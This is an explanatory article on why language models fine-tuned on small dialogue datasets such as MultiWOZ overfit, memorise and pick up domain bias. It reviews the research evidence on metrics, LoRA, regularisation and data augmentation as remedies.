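# Overfitting and domain bias in language models fine-tuned on small dialogue datasets, and data augmentation as a remedy

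## What are overfitting and domain bias in a fine-tuned dialogue model?

Overfitting and domain bias are faults that can appear when developers fine-tune a language model, or train it further, on a small set of conversations. An overfitted model fits its training conversations so closely that it does worse on new conversations of the same kind. A model with domain bias brings the subject matter or style of its training conversations into contexts where they don't belong. Forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before fine-tuning, often accompanies these faults. Researchers have mostly looked for remedies in data augmentation, which enlarges or varies the training data with borrowed, altered or machine-written examples. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2019 to 2023 and concerns models that are tiny by 2026 standards, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

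### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network that estimates the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) after any stretch of text. In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of general text, such as web pages and news articles, and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. The text needs no labels because the next token serves as the correct answer. The resulting pretrained language model can continue almost any passage but has not been trained for a specific task.

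Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training on a dataset for one particular use. In a dialogue dataset, every example pairs a context (the conversation so far) with a reference reply (what a person actually wrote next). The training lowers the average negative log-probability of the reference replies, which Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm*, a survey of fine-tuning methods, write like this:

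$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log p_\theta\bigl(y_i^{(t)}\mid x_i,\,y_i^{(<t)}\bigr)$$

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, N the number of examples, x a context, and T the length of the reference reply. The reply's t-th token is y^(t), and the tokens before it are y^(<t). With natural logarithms, a correct token adds 0.11 to the sum if the model assigned it probability 0.9, and 2.30 if the model assigned it probability 0.1. Training repeatedly adjusts θ to make the reference tokens more probable.

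The formula includes no other measure of a good reply. If the clerk in the data wrote "I booked the train" and the model gives a higher probability to "Your train is booked", the loss goes up, although a traveller would accept either.

Developers start from a pretrained model because conversations with a practical goal are slow and expensive to collect and annotate. In *Hello, It's GPT-2*, Budzianowski and Vulić (2019) write that a system trained only on such data must learn grammar, reasoning and decision-making from very few examples. Pretraining teaches much of the grammar, and fine-tuning has to teach the rest, such as asking for a missing travel day or offering only trains that exist.

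Kulhánek, Hudeček and colleagues built an assistant this way in *AuGPT* (2021), using steps typical of the period. The fine-tuned GPT-2 first reads the conversation and writes the dialogue state, which records what the user has asked for as slots and values (departure: Cambridge, day: Sunday). An ordinary program looks up matching entries in a database and returns how many there are. The model then writes a reply with placeholders for names and times, which the program fills in.

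Supervised fine-tuning is still in use. DeepSeek (2026) trains separate expert models for areas such as mathematics and coding. Each model starts with supervised fine-tuning on data from its area, now followed by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to scores for its own answers.

### How small the datasets are

MultiWOZ (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known dataset for task-oriented dialogue, meaning conversation with a practical goal. To create it, 1,249 crowd workers played tourists in Cambridge with a written task and clerks with access to a database. It contains 10,438 conversations about trains, hotels, restaurants and the like, 8,438 of them for training. That was large for its time, since the six earlier datasets in the paper's comparison hold between 600 and 2,425 dialogues.

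Datasets for open-domain dialogue, which has no fixed goal or subject, are also small. In *Analyzing the Forgetting Problem in Pretrain-Finetuning of Open-domain Dialogue Response Models*, He, Liu and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned models on DailyDialog, which contains written everyday conversations, and Switchboard, which contains transcribed telephone calls. For Switchboard, they had about 1,100 dialogues for training and 50 for testing.

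Pretraining uses far more data than fine-tuning. He, Liu and colleagues pretrained on 2.7 billion words of news, a subset chosen so that the experiments would finish in reasonable time. *What Survives a Loop?* (2026) lists a 40-gigabyte corpus for GPT-2. Current models use far more, according to DeepSeek's figures and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

| Text | Use | Size |
|---|---|---|
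| MultiWOZ, training part | fine-tuning | 8,438 dialogues, 1.5 million tokens |
| DailyDialog, training part | fine-tuning | about 11,000 dialogues, 1.3 million words |
| Switchboard, as He, Liu and colleagues divided it | fine-tuning | about 1,100 dialogues, 1.2 million words |
| News articles that He, Liu and colleagues used | pretraining | 2.7 billion words |
| GPT-2's web text | pretraining | over 8 million documents, 40 gigabytes |
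| Beam (2026) | pretraining | 23.8 trillion tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | pretraining | 33 trillion tokens |

GPT-2's corpus comes to roughly 10 billion tokens at 0.24 tokens per byte, the conversion that *What Survives a Loop?* uses for prose. That is more than 6,000 times the size of MultiWOZ's training set, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's corpus is around 20 million times the size of that set. The number of dialogues can also be a misleading measure of a dataset's size. Switchboard has a tenth as many dialogues as DailyDialog but nearly as many words, because telephone calls are long, so a model fine-tuned on it is trained on plenty of text from very few conversations.

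### Three faults in a train-booking assistant

*Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success* (Nekvinda and Dušek, 2021) includes a full MultiWOZ conversation in which a visitor wants to reach Birmingham New Street by 16:15. The clerk asks which day, and the visitor answers Friday, from Cambridge. The clerk offers train TR2716, which leaves at 13:01 and arrives at 15:44, then books it for three people and gives a reference number. After a question about Queens' College, the clerk thanks the visitor for using the Cambridge TownInfo centre. A developer might fine-tune a model on several thousand conversations like this one and use it to book trains.

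If the next visitor to the imaginary desk also wants a train out of Cambridge but phrases the request in a way that no training dialogue does, an overfitted assistant handles it worse than it would have after less training. Yet it can reproduce the clerk's lines from the Birmingham conversation nearly word for word. During training, the loss on the training dialogues keeps falling while the loss on held-out dialogues stops falling and then rises. He, Liu and colleagues saw this in almost all their fine-tuning runs and stopped each run when the held-out score began to get worse.

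The same assistant shows domain bias when a railway company in another country installs it. If a traveller gives a day but no destination, the assistant fills in Cambridge, the destination in half of MultiWOZ's train dialogues. At the end of the call, it thanks the traveller for using the Cambridge TownInfo centre. Both responses are reasonable in MultiWOZ dialogues, and the assistant may produce them without any overfitting, since it could still do very well on MultiWOZ conversations it has never seen.

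Forgetting is the loss of abilities the model had before fine-tuning. For example, a traveller might mention a film during a booking and get only a stock phrase in reply, even though the model's pretraining included thousands of articles about films. When asked about *Deadpool*, a model fine-tuned by He, Liu and colleagues said only that it was a popular movie. They reasonably caution that a dialogue model doesn't need to stay good at predicting news text, so a higher loss on the pretraining data is a fault only if the model has also lost something it needs for dialogue.

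The literature does not clearly distinguish these terms. Kulhánek and colleagues treat overfitting a small dataset and forgetting general language ability as one event, in which the first causes the second. The two may well have a common cause, but a model can have either problem without the other. "Bias" is used even more loosely. In *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ* (2021), Qian, Beirami and colleagues use it for an uneven distribution of names and values in the data. They decline to call this an error, since it partly reflects the real world and can help a model that has little to learn from. *Weakly Supervised Data Augmentation Through Prompting for Dialogue Understanding* (2022) mentions bias in its ethics section, beside the risk of offensive output, and notes that every dataset has its own biases. "Domain" also has a second meaning in MultiWOZ, where it is a subject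 area such as trains or hotels.

From here on, domain bias means a model's tendency, learned from a skewed dataset, to produce that dataset's content or style where it does not fit. Skew means the unevenness in the data that causes this bias.

### The scores

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, exp(L), and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. On DailyDialog's test set, He, Liu and colleagues measured a perplexity of 24.83 for a model trained only on the dialogues and 11.54 for one first pretrained on news, so the typical probability of the correct token was about 4% for the first model and almost 9% for the second. Perplexities are comparable only when measured on the same text, split into the same tokens.

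BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures how many short word sequences a generated reply shares with the human reference. On MultiWOZ, researchers compute it after replacing names, times and numbers with placeholders. It is a poor measure of conversation quality. Nekvinda and Dušek point out that each turn has a single reference although many replies would be acceptable, and that earlier work found little correlation with human judgement. They also found that a different style of placeholder can shift a system's score by up to 2 points, which is large given that the published scores of 13 systems ranged from 12.0 to 23.6.

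Joint goal accuracy is the share of turns at which every slot and value in the dialogue state is exactly right. After the visitor says they are travelling from Cambridge on Friday, for example, the assistant must have the correct departure, destination, day and arrival time. If only three of the four are right, the turn counts as a miss.

Inform rate and success rate apply to whole dialogues. A dialogue passes the inform test if the system's last offer in each subject area meets the user's conditions. Train TR2716 meets them because it runs from Cambridge to Birmingham on the right day and arrives before 16:15. A dialogue succeeds if it passes the inform test and the system also gave every detail the user wanted, such as a reference number or a postcode.

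Both rates depend heavily on the script that computes them. In *Alternating Recurrent Dialog Model with Large-scale Pre-trained Language Models* (2019), the human clerks' replies get an inform rate of 75.7% from one script and 90.0% from another, so a gap of a few points between two papers may not reflect a real difference between their systems. The usual procedure is also easier than a real conversation, because the system writes each reply as a continuation of the human transcript and never has to recover from its own earlier mistakes.

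### Tests inside and outside the dataset

The problems these scores can reveal depend on which dialogues the developer tests on. Developers usually take the test set from the same dataset as the training dialogues. Budzianowski and colleagues split MultiWOZ at random and kept 1,000 dialogues for testing. These share their city, database, task templates and pool of crowd workers with the training dialogues.

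Such a test can expose overfitting, because memorising particular sentences helps a model little when the test sentences are new. It cannot detect domain bias, because an assistant that guesses Cambridge whenever it is unsure will be right about as often in the test dialogues as in training. Removing this habit might well lower the score. The test also cannot detect forgetting, because no test dialogue requires anything beyond tourist information.

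The test may be too easy even for detecting overfitting. Nekvinda and Dušek checked the goals of the 1,000 test dialogues and found that 174 also appear in the training or development data. The test set contains no new slot-value pairs. A system could in theory memorise the entire database instead of consulting it.

Testing a model outside its dataset means changing something that stayed the same across the training dialogues. Qian and colleagues replaced the names in MultiWOZ's test conversations with names that never occur in training, and a fine-tuned model's joint goal accuracy fell from 56.0% to 27.0%. He, Liu and colleagues checked for forgetting by measuring the loss on news text while they fine-tuned on dialogue, and the loss rose steeply.

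Results from tests outside the training domain need more careful interpretation, since a model can get a name wrong simply because it is unfamiliar. Qian and colleagues therefore also examined the wrong answers. In their example, the model fills in names that appear nowhere in the conversation, which suggests it is reproducing memorised content.

### The remedies

Remedies for these faults fall into three groups, and AuGPT uses all three. Developers can train on related dialogues collected for another purpose or subject area, before or alongside the small target dataset. They can enlarge the target dataset with machine-written dialogues or with paraphrases, often made by back-translation, which translates a sentence into another language and back. They can also train the model on auxiliary tasks at the same time, such as detecting replies that don't match the dialogue state, in the hope that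 parameters shared across tasks will fit the quirks of one dataset less closely.

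## Why does training on a few dialogues lead to overfitting?

Fine-tuning makes whatever parameter changes lower the loss on the training dialogues. Some of these changes also help with conversations the model has never seen, as when it learns that a clerk asks for the travel day before offering a train, while others help only with the training dialogues. With only a few thousand dialogues, the model soon learns most of the general patterns they contain, and further training mostly makes it memorize their details.

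### How a model stores its training dialogues

In the Birmingham conversation, the clerk gives the visitor a reference number. After some training, the model assigns a high probability to words like "your reference number is" because they appear in so many dialogues, but it has no way to predict the number itself. Suppose the number has eight characters, each a separate token and equally likely to be any of 36 letters and digits. At best, the model gives each correct character a probability of 1/36, so the number adds 8 × ln 36, or about 28.7, to the loss. Ten ordinary words predicted with a probability of 0.9 each add about 1.1 in total.

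The model can reduce that loss of 28.7 only by memorizing which string belongs to this conversation. This doesn't help with the next traveller, whose number will be different, and it can do harm. Suppose that in a new conversation the model gives a memorized character a probability of 0.99 and splits the remaining 0.01 evenly among the other 35. If the correct character is one of those 35, its loss is about 8.2, compared with 3.6 for a uniform guess. Memorizing names, prices and unusual phrases has the same effect to a lesser degree.

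Language models have plenty of parameters to memorize the details of a small dialogue dataset. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, about 80 for every token in MultiWOZ's training set, and a model with 8 billion parameters has more than 5,000 per token.

Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, measured how quickly models memorise their training examples during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned models of 1.4 to 70 billion parameters on at most 5,000 examples for up to eight epochs, or full passes over the data. After each epoch, they gave the model 12, 16 or 20 tokens from a training example and checked whether it reproduced the next 20 exactly. The number of examples it could reproduce jumped within the first few epochs, often before perplexity on held-out text had reached its best value. Memorisation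 can therefore begin before overfitting, while the model's predictions for new text are still improving. Their datasets covered classification, question answering, summarisation and instructions rather than multi-turn dialogue, but they were about as small as a typical dialogue dataset.

Memorisation is also uneven across training examples. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 9,723 medical questions and answers. By the tenth epoch, the model could continue its best-memorised example verbatim for more than ten words, although the average training loss was still above 1.0. The average loss is therefore a poor measure of the worst cases of memorisation.

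The pretrained model partly determines which examples will be memorised during fine-tuning. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts memorisation using only signals from the pretrained model. For most of the datasets and models tested, it ranked a memorised example above an unmemorised one at least 90% of the time, so a developer could inspect or remove risky passages before training. Model size also affects memorisation. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) compares four versions of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. After five epochs, the larger versions had memorised more under every method that changed or added to the model's weights.

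### One context, one recorded reply

Random strings are an extreme case of a problem that affects almost every reply in a dialogue. Suppose a traveller says "Please book it for three people", and the replies "I booked the train", "Your train is booked" and "That's all arranged" would be equally good. The clerk in the dataset wrote "I booked the train". Before fine-tuning, the model gives each of these replies a probability of 30%, and unsuitable replies a total of 10%.

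The network computes a raw score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum. If the training could adjust each score directly, one step would change an option's score z by

$$\Delta z=\eta\,(y-p)$$

where p is the option's current probability, y is 1 for the recorded reply and 0 for everything else, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. With η = 1, the recorded reply's score rises by 0.7 in the first epoch, the score of each other good reply falls by 0.3, and the score of the unsuitable replies falls by 0.1. Repeating the step once per epoch gives these probabilities:

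| Epochs | Recorded reply | Each of the other two good replies | All unsuitable replies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 53% | 20% | 7.9% |
| 2 | 68% | 13% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 82% | 7.2% | 3.7% |
| 8 | 91% | 3.6% | 2.1% |

Training pushes the good alternatives down more than the unsuitable replies, because the downward step is proportional to an option's probability. At the start, each good alternative is three times as likely as all the unsuitable replies combined, but after eight epochs it is only 1.8 times as likely.

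Over the same eight epochs, the training loss for this example falls from 1.20 to 0.10. If other clerks use each of the three replies a third of the time, the average loss on their replies rises from 1.20 to 2.24. A training loss that falls while the loss on other replies rises is the usual sign of overfitting, but the model's most probable reply is still a good one.

If a dataset had hundreds of recordings of the same request, the training steps would balance out, and the probability of each of three good replies would settle near one third. Small dialogue datasets rarely have that many, because the context includes the whole conversation so far and few conversations match exactly. Li and colleagues reach the related conclusion that a model is less likely to memorise training data in which the same opening has several continuations, because even the best possible predictor can reproduce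 only the most common one.

### How one example changes the others

In a real network, the three replies are not separate options. They share parameters, so making one more probable also affects the rest. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe the effect of one training step with this approximation:

$$\Delta\log p(y\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\,A(x_o)\,K(x_o,x_u)\,G(x_u,y_u)$$

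Here x_u is the input the model has just trained on, and x_o is any input whose predictions we want to track. G is the gap between the predicted probabilities and the recorded answer, which is p − y in the booking example. K measures how strongly an update for one input moves the scores for another. In the booking example, it links each option only to itself. A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability.

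Ren and Sutherland tested this on 5,000 examples from each of two public collections of prompts and replies, with models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. Every 25 updates, they measured the average log-probability of several kinds of reply to 500 of the training prompts. The recorded replies became more probable throughout. ChatGPT's rephrasings of them, which the model never trained on, became slightly more probable at first and then steadily less probable. Early in training, the rephrasings' similarity to the recorded reply raises their probability. As the model comes to predict the recorded reply well, G shrinks and so does this benefit, while the probabilities must still add up to one. Recorded replies with their words shuffled, which resemble nothing in the data, became less probable from the start.

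The probability of replies that belonged to *other* training prompts kept rising. For the train assistant, this would mean that a clerk's answer about a hotel slowly becomes more probable after a question about trains. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) found something similar in the output of much larger models in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*. When a fine-tuned LLaMA-2 model wrote something incorrect, the wrong words had often come from training examples on similar subjects. The effect was stronger when training had changed all the model's parameters.

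### Why large models often generalise anyway

If spare parameters always led to memorisation and nothing else, fine-tuning a billion-parameter model on a few thousand examples would be hopeless, and it plainly isn't. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, argue that the number of parameters is the wrong thing to count. They fine-tuned models while allowing changes only in a small, randomly chosen subspace:

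$$\theta=\theta_0+P(\theta_d)$$

θ₀ holds the pretrained parameters, θ_d is a short list of d trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random projection that spreads those few numbers over all the parameters. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score of ordinary fine-tuning. RoBERTa-Large, a model of 2019 with hundreds of millions of parameters, needed only 207 numbers to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases, a task with about 3,700 training examples. The figure fell as pretraining went on, and it was generally lower for larger models. Pretraining, on this view, does most of the work, and fine-tuning adds only a short instruction.

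A short instruction is too short to store a dataset's details. If each of MultiWOZ's 8,438 training dialogues contained one random eight-character reference number, storing all the reference numbers would take about 44 kilobytes, while 207 ordinary 32-bit numbers hold less than one kilobyte.

The argument has gaps, however. Ninety per cent of the full score is a loose standard. If full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, 76.5% is enough, and on a yes-or-no task a coin flip already gets 50%. Writing a reply is also a much larger problem than giving a yes-or-no answer. Most importantly, even if a small subspace contains a good solution, ordinary fine-tuning may not stay there. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) found that the weight changes in fully fine-tuned Llama-2 models were complex and grew more so as training continued.

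Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that even successful fine-tuning can damage what a model learned in pretraining. Across ten tests on image classifiers, full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on images like the training images, compared with 83% for training the output layer alone. On images of a different kind, full fine-tuning averaged 59%, compared with 66% for training the output layer alone.

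Their proof uses a simplified network in which a feature extractor turns each input into a few useful numbers, called features, and an output layer turns those into an answer. Each update to the extractor is a combination of the training inputs, so the features change for inputs that resemble the training data and stay the same for inputs that have nothing in common with it. Meanwhile, the output layer adapts to the changed features, so it no longer fits the unchanged features of unfamiliar inputs. Early stopping doesn't solve this, because in the proof no point during full fine-tuning does as well on unfamiliar inputs as training the output layer alone. Training the output layer first and then the whole network gave 10 points more accuracy on unfamiliar images than full fine-tuning, and 1 point more on familiar ones.

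It is uncertain how far this applies to dialogue models, because the damage in the proof comes largely from attaching a new, untrained output layer. A model like GPT-2 keeps its pretrained output layer when a developer fine-tunes it to write replies. Aghajanyan and colleagues measure how much a model must change to do well on the training task, while Kumar and colleagues study how fine-tuning affects its performance on other inputs. A fine-tuned assistant could therefore handle new train bookings well, for the reason Aghajanyan and colleagues give, and still get worse at other tasks.

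Held-out loss can also overstate the damage from overfitting, as it does in the booking example. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 and Llama models on 5,000 examples from each of four business tasks, including customer support. Held-out loss was lowest after about two epochs and then rose in every run, by 40 to 120% on the harder tasks by the eighth epoch. Answer quality, as judged by another model, held steady or improved. The training answers had been refined until they passed the same quality test, so the judge may score a model that copies them higher than a real customer would. Even so, a rising held-out loss alone does not show that the replies have become worse.

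### What the usual safeguards restrict

Early stopping limits the number of training updates. In the booking example, the probabilities would stay at the values in one of the table's middle rows. Developers normally stop when held-out loss is at its lowest, which is too late to prevent recitation, given what Slack and Al Moubayed found. They instead tried stopping when the model's continuations shared more than about 20% of their four- to six-token sequences with the training text, and this cut verbatim memorisation with little loss of performance. Early stopping also doesn't enlarge the dataset. When O'Neill and colleagues replaced repeated passes over 5,000 examples with the same number of steps on 10,000 different ones, held-out loss fell in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average.

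Weight decay toward the pretrained weights restricts distance. Ordinary weight decay pulls every parameter toward zero. This version pulls each one back to its value before fine-tuning, by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$L(\theta)+\lambda\,\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{pre}}\rVert^2$$

A larger λ penalizes moving far from θ_pre more heavily, so the model changes only where the dialogues contain strong and repeated evidence for the change. He, Liu and colleagues tried this in 2019 and lowered test perplexity on DailyDialog from 11.54 to 11.19, with smaller gains on Switchboard (26.37 to 26.25) and on film dialogue (28.06 to 27.80). Mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data did slightly better.

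Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to rely on one exact combination of units to recall a passage. He, Liu and colleagues already used a dropout rate of 10%, and raising it brought little or no improvement. They suggest the architecture was well tuned to begin with.

Layer freezing keeps some layers at their pretrained values. Freezing the bottom layers made little or no difference in the same experiments, and training fewer parameters doesn't reliably reduce memorisation. Slack and Al Moubayed trained only the top layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. When they unfroze more layers, the model memorised less in the first few epochs and more in the later ones. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, cites a 2022 comparison in which training only the output layer carried the highest risk of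 memorisation.

### Low-rank updates

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the pretrained weights untouched and learns a restricted correction to them. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the fine-tuned matrix is

$$W+\gamma AB$$

where A has d rows and r columns, B has r rows and k columns, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. The rank r is small, usually between 8 and 64. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 16, the developer trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The correction can only combine r patterns, so it suits changes that apply across many inputs better than thousands of unrelated exceptions.

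Ghosh and colleagues found that LoRA changed mainly the openings of sentences and their style, while full fine-tuning changed the text throughout. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning but forgot less. They trained Llama-2-7B on about 100,000 programming exercises. With rank-64 LoRA, the model solved 42% of the problems in a coding test, compared with about 50% after full fine-tuning. On three tests of general knowledge and common sense, the LoRA model averaged 51% and the fully fine-tuned one 41%. LoRA also preserved these abilities better than dropout or weight decay did.

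Those datasets are far larger than most dialogue datasets. O'Neill and colleagues used a closer size, 5,000 examples per task, to train models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning reached an equal or lower held-out loss than LoRA in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. LoRA did not prevent overfitting, since its held-out loss also rose after about two epochs. It also damaged the model's ability to follow unrelated instructions about as much as full fine-tuning did.

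This conflicts with the result of Biderman and colleagues, and the training settings may explain part of the difference. O'Neill and colleagues used a learning rate for LoRA about 33 times as high as for full fine-tuning. In a single further run, keeping the rate high throughout instead of gradually lowering it damaged instruction-following much more. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, a 2026 review, also cites evidence that LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared the two methods for training a classifier to recognise unsafe prompts, and the results were inconclusive until the researchers tuned the learning rate for each method. The methods then practically tied, with LoRA averaging 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07% over 15 runs each.

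LoRA may have a limited effect on overfitting because it still trains many parameters. At rank 64 on Qwen3-8B, it trains roughly 250 million, equal to about 3% of the model's size. That is more than 160 for each token in MultiWOZ's training set, and far more than the 207 that Aghajanyan and colleagues trained. Developers can also restrict LoRA further. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that adding a penalty to LoRA's training loss gave a better balance between learning and forgetting on Llama-3.1-8B.

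### Replacing names with placeholders

Delexicalisation, the placeholder method that AuGPT uses, changes the text, whereas the safeguards described so far restrict the model. The clerk's line "TR2716 leaves at 13:01" becomes "[train] leaves at [time]". The reference number that contributed 28.7 to the loss becomes a single predictable token, so the model no longer has to memorise it. Replies from thousands of clerks who quoted different trains now follow the same few sentence patterns, which brings the dataset a little closer to having several recorded replies for each context.

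Placeholders do not change the clerks' phrasing or the order of their questions, so the model can still memorise both. They also do not help when the model has to write the actual value. For example, to record that a traveller wants to leave from Cambridge, the model must write "Cambridge" in the dialogue state. Qian and colleagues found that accuracy on this task fell by more than half when they swapped in unfamiliar names.

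## How serious is the overfitting in practice?

A rising held-out loss matters only if the assistant also starts making worse decisions or writing worse replies. This is easiest to check in intent detection, the step in which a dialogue system sorts each user message into one of a fixed list of requests. A bank's assistant, for example, has to tell a customer who wants to cancel a transfer from one whose cash withdrawal failed. Each message has one correct label, so accuracy is the percentage of messages labeled correctly.

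### Five examples per intent

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisit Few-shot Intent Classification with PLMs*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on one to ten labelled messages per intent. Both language models analyse text instead of writing it, and the versions used have about 110 million parameters. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but better pretraining. On BANKING77, a collection of customer questions with 77 intents, five examples per intent give only 385 training messages. The researchers trained for 200 epochs, which leaves ample time to overfit.

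Test accuracy levelled off and stayed flat for the rest of training, with both models and with one or five examples per intent. The models still did better on training messages than on new ones, but that gap narrowed quickly between one example and five. Because accuracy stayed flat, there is no need to hold out labelled messages for early stopping. With five examples per intent, holding out even one of them would remove a fifth of the training set.

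The usual remedy at the time was to train on other people's data first. IsoIntentBERT, for example, trains BERT on a public dataset with 150 intents from many subject areas before fine-tuning it on the small target dataset. These are the accuracies on BANKING77, averaged over five runs:

| Method | BERT, 5 examples | BERT, 10 examples | RoBERTa, 5 examples | RoBERTa, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
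| Direct fine-tuning | 69.0% | 78.9% | 76.1% | 84.8% |
| Other intent data first (IsoIntentBERT and its RoBERTa version) | 71.8% | 81.3% | 75.1% | 84.5% |
| DFT++ | 72.9% | 82.7% | 78.9% | 86.1% |

On one intent dataset, with five examples per intent, outside data added 2.8 points to BERT's accuracy, but RoBERTa did about a point better with direct fine-tuning than with outside data. Across that dataset and three others, outside data added an average of 2.9 points to BERT's accuracy at five examples and 2.1 at ten. For RoBERTa the averages were 0.2 and 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. The advantage was largest with a single example per intent. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa helped more than outside data, adding 7 points at five examples, and so did going from five examples to ten, which added 9 or 10.

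DFT++ is the researchers' own attempt to get more out of the few examples they had. One part of it, context augmentation, uses GPT-J, a text-writing model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-J receives the name of an intent and its five example messages, and continues the list. DFT++ then trains the classifier on two objectives at once:

$$L_{\text{ce}}(D;\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{mlm}}(D_{\text{aug}};\theta)$$

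The first term is the loss for choosing the right intent for the labelled messages D. The second, weighted by λ, is the loss for guessing hidden words in D_aug, which holds both the labelled and the generated messages. The generated messages have no intent labels because GPT-J often drifts off the subject. Asked for more messages about declined cash withdrawals, it produced one about a stolen wallet. That message would be a bad labelled example, but it still gives BERT practice with the way bank customers write. On HWU64, a dataset with 64 intents, BERT's accuracy was 75.1% without GPT-J's messages, 70.7% with them added as labelled examples, and 76.7% with them added without labels.

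The other part is self-distillation, in which a new model of the same design learns to reproduce the finished model's scores for every intent. DFT++ repeats this five or six times to make the classifier use more than one clue. In "How safe is visiting Canada this week", both "safe" and "visiting" point to a travel alert, but a classifier trained on very few examples may learn to use only one of them. On BANKING77, almost all of the gain came from the generated text. Generated text alone raised BERT to 72.2%, while self-distillation alone left it at 68.9%.

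DFT++ overtook the two strongest outside-data methods at four examples per intent with BERT and at two with RoBERTa. With fewer examples, outside data was clearly better. DFT++ still had outside help. GPT-J had learned how bank customers write from its pretraining text, and the researchers chose the learning rates and other settings on messages from another intent dataset. *Few-Shot Query Intent Detection via Relation-Aware Prompt Learning* (2025) includes DFT++ among thirteen baselines, alongside general language models 60 to 70 times BERT's size that receive instructions but no training examples. A developer today can therefore skip fine-tuning for this step.

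An intent classifier also avoids many of the train-booking assistant's problems. It can output only one of 77 labels, so it can never give a customer a memorised reference number. A model that writes replies chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and He, Liu and colleagues found that held-out loss got worse when they trained such models on everyday dialogue. Accuracy on BANKING77 doesn't measure domain bias either because, as in MultiWOZ, the test data come from the same collection as the training data.

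### Failed runs and the optimiser

Small datasets also had a reputation for producing unreliable models. A developer could fine-tune BERT twice on the same few thousand examples, changing only the random seed, and get one good model and one no better than guessing. The seed determines the starting values of the new output layer and the order of the training examples. Researchers commonly blamed this instability on the small size of the dataset or on forgetting.

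Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, trained BERT 50 times on RTE, a set of about 2,500 sentence pairs where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. In 48% of the runs, accuracy stayed below 55%. They traced most of these failures to Adam, the optimiser that turns gradients into parameter updates. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient g and another of its square:

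$$m_t=0.9\,m_{t-1}+0.1\,g_t,\qquad v_t=0.999\,v_{t-1}+0.001\,g_t^2$$

Each update is proportional to m/√v. Both averages start at zero and so are too small at first. Because v catches up much more slowly than m, and the update divides by its square root, the early updates come out too large. Standard Adam compensates by multiplying the update at step t by

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-0.999^{\,t}}}{1-0.9^{\,t}}$$

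The optimiser released with BERT left out Adam's bias-correction factor. By the formula, its updates were 3.2 times too large at the first step, 6.5 times at the tenth, and still 2.2 times at step 234, the end of three epochs on RTE with a batch size of 32. On a very large dataset, most of the training happens after this error has become small, which explains why the failures seemed specific to small datasets.

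Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, found that gradients in BERT's lower layers had almost vanished in the failed runs. The training loss stayed near ln 2 (about 0.69), the loss of a model that gives both answers a probability of one half. These models had not learned even their training examples, so they were underfit rather than overfit.

They also tested the effect of dataset size by cutting three datasets to 1,000 examples each and training BERT on each one with 25 seeds. Many runs failed after three epochs of training, but only one of the 75 failed when they trained for as many steps as on the full dataset. Accuracy was still lower than with all the data, so having fewer examples reduced accuracy but didn't make training less reliable.

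Both groups recommend training longer on small datasets, whereas a fear of overfitting would suggest training less. Mosbach and colleagues raised average accuracy on RTE from 50.9% to 67.3% by restoring the missing factor and training for 20 epochs instead of three. Accuracy on held-out examples did not drop even when the training loss had fallen to 0.00001. Zhang, Wu and colleagues cut MNLI, a much larger dataset of the same kind as RTE, to 1,000 examples, and longer training raised accuracy from 52.2% to 67.5%. On three of the four datasets they left at full size, longer training changed the score by 0.6 points or less.

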